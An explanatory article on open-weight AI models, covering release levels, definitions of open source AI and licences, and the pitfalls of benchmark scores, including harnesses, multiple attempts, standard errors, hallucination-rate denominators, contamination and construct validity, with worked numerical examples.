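# Open-weight models and how non-experts can judge claims about AI

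## What a model is, and what is published when its weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on computers their developers control, and outsiders can use them only through an app or a programming interface, if at all.

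Most claims about what an AI system can do, or how dangerous it is, come from the company that built it. When the company publishes the weights, other people can repeat some of its tests on the same model. How much they can repeat depends on what else the company released with the weights, and developers use the word "open" for releases that include very different things.

### How a language model produces text

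A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A small program, the tokenizer, cuts the input into tokens and swaps each one for a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. The computer then puts these numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the fixed quantities. Out comes one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

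probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens)

Here e is about 2.718, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose.

In this invented example, a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 as the next token after "The capital of Australia is". At a temperature of 1, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each of these by their sum, 11.11, gives the middle column below.

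| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token. A low temperature makes the top token nearly certain, while a high one spreads the chances out. At a temperature of 1, this toy model has about a 1.7% chance (0.665 to the tenth power) of naming Canberra ten times in a row. So a single screenshot of a right or wrong answer is weak evidence about a model.

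### Where the weights come from

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If that token is "Canberra", a probability of 66.5% gives a penalty of 0.41, and a probability of 9% gives 2.41. The training program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the penalty, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

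A pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, reward the answers that human or automatic raters prefer, and train it on problems that a computer can mark, such as sums or programs that must pass a test. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also comes largely from this later training, which changes the same weights that pretraining set.

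The same model name can therefore refer to different sets of weights. The French company Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 model, which has a trillion parameters (another word for weights), on the download site Hugging Face in October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three weeks of extra training had by then raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Any score from before that training was measured on different weights.

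### The model and the product around it

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, defines an AI model as the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the parameters, and the code that runs them. The AI apps people use on their phones contain much more. They usually include a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before whatever the user types. They may also include filters, which are separate programs that block or replace a question or an answer, and a search engine and other tools whose results the software pastes into the text.

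Suppose a town elected a new mayor last month, and someone asks three services who the mayor is. All three run a model with the same weights, trained on data that ended a year ago. The first service passes the question straight to the model and returns the old mayor's name. The second runs a web search, puts the results above the question, and returns the new mayor's name. The third belongs to a bank whose system prompt restricts the conversation to bank accounts, and it returns a polite refusal. The answers differ because the model received different text each time, which changed the probabilities of the tokens it could produce.

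Outsiders often cannot tell which of these layers produced what they saw. White, Haddad and colleagues observed in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) that developers disclose little about their guardrails, or about whether they alter, filter or replace prompts and outputs. This ambiguity also affects published scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one comparison of leading models includes two closed ones, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, "as deployed systems with fallbacks", meaning that a backup handles requests the main model does not. Their scores are for a whole product, whereas a downloaded model's score is normally for the weights and whatever software the tester put around them.

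### The ladder of release

Developers can stop at any of several points between telling the world about a model and handing over everything that went into it.

| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Statements and test results, if the developer publishes any | Everything else |
| Chat app | Answers from the finished product | Weights, system prompt, filters, settings, and the power to change or withdraw the product |
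| Programming interface | Answers to requests that a program can send by the thousand, usually with the outsider's own system prompt and some control over settings | Weights, any filters on the developer's side, and the power to change or withdraw access |
| Downloadable weights | Files that run on the outsider's own machines, unchanged for as long as the outsider keeps them | Training data and training code |
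| Weights with data and code | The means to study how the model came to be, and to build a similar one | Little beyond unwritten know-how and the computers |

Access at the second and third steps can end suddenly. In 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) cites this as a warning to anyone who depends on closed models. By contrast, once people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them or monitor their use. White and colleagues list both facts among the distinctive properties of open models. Developers sometimes announce weights without releasing them, and Mozilla's September 2026 ranking has a separate category for models whose promised weights had not been delivered.

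OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025, is a typical case of the fourth step. GeekWire reported that OpenAI disclosed many details of the architecture, including the number of layers and the total and active parameters. The models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the weights take part in computing each token. OpenAI disclosed only that the training data had a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open source projects, compares weights without the rest to a compiled binary, the machine-readable form of a program, which runs but which a person cannot read. The comparison slightly understates what people can do with weights, since anyone with suitable hardware can train them further on new data, and many people do. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, instead compares them to a cake without its recipe, since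 one can add icing but the ingredients are already baked in.

Someone who has the files may still be unable to run the model. In a common format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 27 billion weights fills 54 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. Mistral's trillion-weight model fills 2,000 gigabytes. Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the files smaller but may make the model behave worse. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer survey.

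The most open releases allow research that can't be done with the finished weights alone. Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, comes with its full training data and with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes how researchers used these to insert new information into the training data and then observe how the model retained or lost it.

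### Two definitions of open

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. A system qualifies if everyone is free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Since these freedoms mean little without the materials, the definition also requires the developer to provide:

- the parameters, under terms that the Initiative approves;
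- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This means a full description of all the training data, with its origin and how the developer selected it, and a list of where to get whatever is publicly available or for sale.

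The third item does not require the data itself, and critics objected. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. He is right that a developer who holds data it cannot share may describe it and still qualify. He also complained that the definition permits secret mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement for the complete training code. The lack of a data requirement has mattered less in practice than one might expect. According to *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, a post on the Initiative's forum, a check of about a dozen systems found that the ones that qualified had released their datasets anyway. The question remains open, and Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a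 series of meetings on the definition's future.

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues wrote for a Linux Foundation project, grades releases instead of passing or failing them. It divides a model into 17 components and sorts them into three classes, each containing the one before. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a talk on the tool that applies the framework, lists what each class lets a user do.

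| Class | Main components it adds | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, modify, fine-tune, redistribute, sell |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model; evaluation data | Understand the training process, validate benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Training datasets, data-preparation code, intermediate checkpoints, full research paper | Audit the model end to end, reproduce a similar one |

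A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card is the equivalent for a dataset. White and colleagues say that the lowest class does not give outsiders enough to confirm all of a developer's claims.

The framework separates completeness from openness, which the word "open" tends to blur. Completeness is how many of the components the developer has released, and openness is whether each one has a licence that lets people use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The framework is as strict about licences as the older software tradition, since a release gets no class if any component required for Class III has a restrictive licence.

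The Open Source Initiative describes its requirements as a threshold within the framework's range of classes. Judging by the component lists, that threshold falls roughly between Class II and Class I, closer to Class I. The definition requires the code that prepared the training data, which the framework requires only for Class I, so a Class II release can fail the definition. But the definition is less demanding than Class I, because it accepts a description of data that the developer cannot share and mentions intermediate checkpoints only as something a release might include.

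### Why most "open" models meet neither

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Initiative's definition asks for. But the ten criteria that Mozilla lists with this comparison come from the Initiative's older definition of open source software. They cover licence terms such as redistribution and discrimination between users, and none mentions training data, so a release can meet all ten without providing the data recipe.

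On licences the picture is mixed. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who helped build Olmo, sorts the main models by their terms. DeepSeek's models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo carry the MIT licence, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 carry Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that allow nearly any use. Other developers write their own conditions:

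- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once revenue passes $20 million.
- GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion.
- Llama 4 obliges users to display "Built with Llama", a kind of condition that, Lambert remarks, has largely never stuck.
- The terms of Gemma's first three generations let Google restrict use remotely.

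Courts have tested few of these clauses. Readers can't infer a model's licence from its family name, since GLM moved from a standard licence to a custom one between two versions, and Gemma moved from a custom licence to a standard one. Interconnects' catalogue, *Artifacts Hub*, also lists GLM-5.3 under a custom licence.

Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first report had a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves for software, according to the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). The article adds that this does not make them open source AI, because of the data. Lambert, whose classification supports Mozilla on this point, lists the model families from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Meta as open weights and reserves "open source" for projects that also publish training data and code. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses "open distribution"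 for the usual arrangement, in which people can download the model and run it privately but cannot see what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does.

Mozilla's count of zero out of sixteen depends on which releases are considered notable, and it doesn't mean that no model has been released in full. Mozilla's own introduction praises a national model from Switzerland whose makers released all of it.

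Most models on Hugging Face don't qualify for even the framework's lowest class, because they have no licence. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, found that almost 70% of the models there lack one, slightly more than the 65% that White and colleagues cited in 2024. This probably matters less than it sounds, since 85.6% of the site's models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Well-known releases with a standard licence are more likely to fall short on documentation. Class III requires a data card that covers how the developer collected the data, and one line about a focus on science and coding doesn't explain that.

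Whether a borderline model counts as open depends on the definition used. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron as truly open source, whereas Lambert says that Nvidia has released a good amount of the data but not all of it. Lambert lists BLOOM, a large community project from 2022, as fully open, but White and colleagues don't call it open because its licence restricts some uses. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* proposes assessing data, code, weights and documentation separately rather than classing a model as simply open or closed. This approach is more useful for checking claims, because different claims require different components to check. Below, "open-weight" means only that anyone can download the weights, and "fully open" means that the training code and the training data, or a full account of the data, are public too.

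### Who publishes weights now

Hugging Face held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026. Chinese developers made most of the popular ones. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report, names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek, and says other people have built over 170,000 models on Qwen. MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, publish large models as well. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China, according to Mozilla. The 凤凰网 summary also puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones on some benchmarks.

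American publishers include Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI. Release counts somewhat overstate American output. Nvidia and AMD each posted more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, but 华尔街见闻 reports that many of these were versions tuned to the companies' own chips. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in that period were adaptations of Chinese models. The largest original American models were Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion. The largest Chinese release had 2.78 trillion. Mistral is the main European publisher.

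Fully open projects come mostly from non-profits, universities and public bodies. Besides Ai2's Olmo, Lambert names the Marin project, Hugging Face's SmolLM, and EleutherAI's Pythia, a set of models of increasing size for studying how behaviour changes with scale. A public consortium trained Apertus, the Swiss model that Mozilla praises, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

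## How a benchmark score is made, and where it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the public usually sees its result as a single number. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reported that it scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, compared with 91% for Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6. To produce a score, someone has to choose the tasks, set up the model, decide how many tries it gets, mark its answers, average the marks and publish the result. Each step can change the score even if the model's weights stay the same.

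### Choosing the tasks

On GPQA Diamond the two models look equal. Other tests in the same evaluation give a different picture.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |

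Anyone who published only the first two rows could truthfully call the models equal. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with leading US models on tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report and on tests missing from that report. DeepSeek V4 looked roughly level with the US models on the first group and worse on several of the second. The second group included two held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI says it fixed its list of tests in advance, which stops it from choosing tests by their outcome, though any list still reflects a view of which skills matter.

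The developer may also have a stake in the test. OpenAI's o3 model scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI, which built it, not to disclose this until the day OpenAI presented o3. Readers would have wanted to know about the funding, even though paying for a test doesn't change a model's answers.

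### The prompt and the harness

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and spending limits. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and much of it goes into the harness. Even the format of a question can change the score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models that had only been through pretraining. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark dropped sharply when the researchers put the questions in the official chat format, which the models had never seen.

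The effects are much larger when a model has to act over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a model must work out the rules by playing. Its scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long record. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

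OpenAI had an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, soon found a similar effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for ARC Prize's standard harness and for a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's features for keeping track of a long session.

| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
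| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting alone moves the score by 45 points in the standard harness but by about three in the adapter. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

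People disagree about which harness is fair. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for one benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, but those conditions can suit one model better than another, and Sol was trained on the assumption that it would keep its reasoning. The adapter is closer to what people get in OpenAI's own products. The adapter result is therefore more useful to someone buying those products, while the standard result is a better starting point for comparing companies.

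GPQA Diamond needs no tools or long sessions, so its scores depend less on how the test is set up. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result and used the match to check that it had set the model up properly. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budgets.

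### How many tries the model gets

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance on each try has a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries, 59% in four, and 89% in ten (1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89). Testers write the one-try score as "pass@1" and the ten-try score as "pass@10". A chart that compares one model's pass@10 with another model's pass@1 is misleading.

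The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra's launch results included a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of taking programs apart. A model that solved each task on 70% of tries would get the same score, since 1 − 0.3^4 is about 0.992. But this formula overstates the benefit of extra tries when tasks differ in difficulty, as real ones do, so Astra's one-try average may have been much higher than 70%. At the extreme, a model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 20% however many tries it gets.

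Whether it is fair to count extra tries depends on whether the user can tell which one succeeded. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked, so the ten-try score may be the relevant one for security risks. A patient given ten different answers to a medical question can't tell which is right.

A stricter rule, written pass^k, counts a task as passed only if all k attempts succeed. A model with an 80% chance of success per attempt passes all five attempts only 33% of the time (0.8^5), but its chance of succeeding at least once is above 99.9%. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis generally scores models on one attempt but applies the stricter rule to one of its data-analysis tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

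### Marking the answers

For a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, a program can pick out the chosen letter and compare it with the answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that 81% marked at least some answers by exact match. Exact matching takes little effort and is consistent, but a right answer in an unexpected format can get no marks. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, such as a structured data file, which can itself be difficult to produce.

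Free-form answers need a grader, which is often another language model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, scores rose slightly on the affected tests, although the tested models had not changed.

The marking rule can affect a score more than the judge does. GDP.pdf, a test of reading long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. Its headline score counts a task only if the answer meets every criterion. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only about 26% of tasks (0.9 to the power 12.75). GPT-6 Astra's headline score in September 2026 was 33.2%. A model could score this low while meeting more than nine criteria in ten.

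Answer keys contain mistakes too. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key for its long-document test, and stopped counting slow but correct programs as failures on a coding test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Humanity's Last Exam, a widely quoted set of 2,500 expert questions, is "known to have lots of issues". They used it anyway because they found no close substitute. The exam's makers have since released a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

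Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If five of the 198 answers in GPQA Diamond's key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would get 193 marks, or 97.5%. A higher score would suggest that the model had seen the key or had made the same mistakes as its writers.

### The standard error

The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Another 198 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this luck:

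standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For DeepSeek's 90%, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the model's true rate, which is the share it would get right on an unlimited supply of such questions. So 90% on this test is compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 94%.

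Opus 4.6's 91% has a standard error of 2.0 points, and DeepSeek's 90% has a standard error of 2.1. When two scores come from separate samples, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(2.1² + 2.0²), or 2.9 points. These scores differ by one point, or two questions (180 right answers against 178). Two equally good models would show a gap this large more often than not. The test would need nearly 7,000 questions for a one-point gap at this level to reach twice its standard error. The larger gap between DeepSeek's 90% and GPT-5.5's 96% in the same evaluation is more than two standard errors.

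The models answered the same questions, though, so comparing them question by question is more precise. Most of the luck cancels out because a question's difficulty affects both models, and only the questions on which they differ help show which model is better. Suppose Opus alone was right on six questions, DeepSeek alone was right on four, and they agreed on the other 188. The standard error of the difference is then about √10 ÷ 198, or 1.6 points instead of 2.9.

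Even comparing the models question by question can't separate 90% from 91%. In the most favourable case for Opus, the models would differ on only two questions and Opus would be right on both, which could happen by chance as easily as a coin landing heads twice. The method helps a good deal when the models are more closely matched and the test is longer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a test of 164 programming questions, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduces the error to between 1 and 2 points.

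Few developers publish the question-by-question results that outsiders would need for this. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that they at least report standard errors and paired differences. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty in a score, because it treats every question as separate evidence. Ten rewordings of one question provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that properly accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small,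 which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. No standard error covers a bad harness or a wrong answer key, since these push the score in one direction however many questions there are.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. Models get no search engine or other tools, and the prompt tells them that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its best-known figure:

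hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This means the model guessed wrong on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate excludes questions it answered correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of what the model says is false.

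Suppose the model's accuracy were 50%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 50 correctly and get 59% of the other 50 wrong, so about 30% of all its responses would be wrong. If it declined the remaining 20 or so questions, with no partly right answers, about 37% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. The first two rows below are from Jackson and colleagues' results for two 2025 models, and the other two rows are calculated from them.

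| | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong, out of answers given (ignoring partly right ones) | 56% | 58% |

Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it declined most of the questions that it couldn't answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, even though its hallucination rate makes it look three times as reliable. The questions are hard by design, so these figures don't describe everyday use, especially of a chatbot that can search the web.

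A hallucination rate can go up as a model improves. If a model gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, still gets 20 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

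Other tests use the word "hallucination" for something else. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the same model at 51%. OpenAI's figure seems to come from an internal test. According to TNW, two Stanford researchers told reporters that OpenAI's system card, its published report on the model, had "barely any details" about that test and did not give the number of questions.

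A model's score can also count questions it isn't equipped to answer. In the cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, 272 of the 1,000 questions include an image. Artificial Analysis scores models that can't read images on all 1,000. Such a model would score 44% if it got 60% of the text questions right and none of the image questions.

### Averaging several tests

Many rankings combine several benchmarks into one index, so someone has to decide how much each counts. The current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category at a quarter each. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical model from school testing, instead of a plain average.

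GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, while Artificial Analysis was changing its index. According to TNW, Astra first scored 61, level with its predecessor and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The next day the firm dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests of office work, which put Astra four points above its predecessor. After another change of tests, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, and by 9 September Astra was six points ahead of its predecessor. The firm had been planning a new version for months and published its reasons, so there is no sign that it meant to favour anyone. But the drop from 61 to 53 and the rise to joint first place are not evidence that Astra itself changed.

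### Publishing the number

Developers choose which of their results to publish, and they sometimes revise them. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the Astra launch post. In the first copy, Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. About three hours later its score was 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. Astra's own score of 97.6% didn't change, so for a few hours its lead looked much bigger.

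OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the test harness and the run. A swing of nearly ten points is larger than that. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He proposes that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

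TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published post gave 99.99%. The first figure matches the result of ARC Prize's run at maximum effort, and the second is close to the result of its run at high effort. Publishing the best of several runs raises the reported score, much as allowing a model extra attempts does. A developer may also publish results for a version it never releases, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4 in 2025.

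### When the model has seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on vast amounts of web text and people post benchmark questions and solutions online. A contaminated model can get a high score by reproducing answers from its training data.

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. They gave models the first 60% of each question and had them continue the text. Most questions could be continued in many sensible ways, so reproducing the rest word for word suggests memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the questions, although it had seen only part of each.

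Some endings are easy to guess, so the researchers ran two controls. They gave the same questions to a model of similar size, Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which completed only 3.8% of them exactly. They also tested both models on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which has 100 problems published after Qwen2.5, and neither completed any. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of the new ones. The pattern was the same for an American school competition. Given 60% of each question, Qwen completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025.

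This contamination had already misled researchers. Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had mostly led the model to reproduce answers it had already memorized.

The study doesn't show how many points of Qwen's MATH-500 score came from memory, or that the model was bad at mathematics. Qwen seemed stronger than Llama on the fresh problems too. Models don't always memorise old public questions. Qwen completed only 0.4% of the questions in MinervaMath, another public set, when given the first 60% of each.

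A benchmark's makers can watch for contamination by publishing some questions and keeping the rest private. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026, it found an average difference of only 0.2 points between the two sets across 86 models. Models could not yet have trained on the newly published questions, so the result mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. A gap that opens later could therefore be a sign of contamination.

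### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Even an uncontaminated, precise score may not support the claim people base on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as "reasoning" or "safety". The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't measure intelligence or personality directly.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks to check whether they measured what they were meant to. Only 53% came with any evidence that they did. Of the benchmarks that had a definition of what they measured, 48% used a contested one, as is common in tests of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are a rough guide to research practice, because the review covers conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out many benchmarks that companies now quote, and two reviewers reading the same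 paper agreed only moderately.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. It is a set of school mathematics word problems that its makers presented as a test of informal reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they become more doubtful as claims broaden towards "logical reasoning". They give a similar warning about AIME, the American school mathematics competition. Pupils sit it without calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers, and success on it would not predict how well a model handles awkward ones.

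*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics tests to explain two statistical checks. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on these benchmarks should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of something else. Jackson and colleagues found an example of the separation that the second check looks for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on their general index but had a high hallucination rate, so a reader couldn't have inferred one from the other.

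Claims of "human level" performance need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks.

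### When a benchmark fills up

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. GPQA Diamond is now saturated. Experts with doctorates score 65% on it, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with access to the web. Leading models score above 90%, the differences between them are about the size of the standard error, and a few errors in the answer key could account for much of the remaining gap to 100%. Artificial Analysis called GPQA Diamond saturated when removing it from the index. ARC-AGI-3 became saturated faster. It came out in March 2026, and by September one model had scored 99.9% with the more generous harness.

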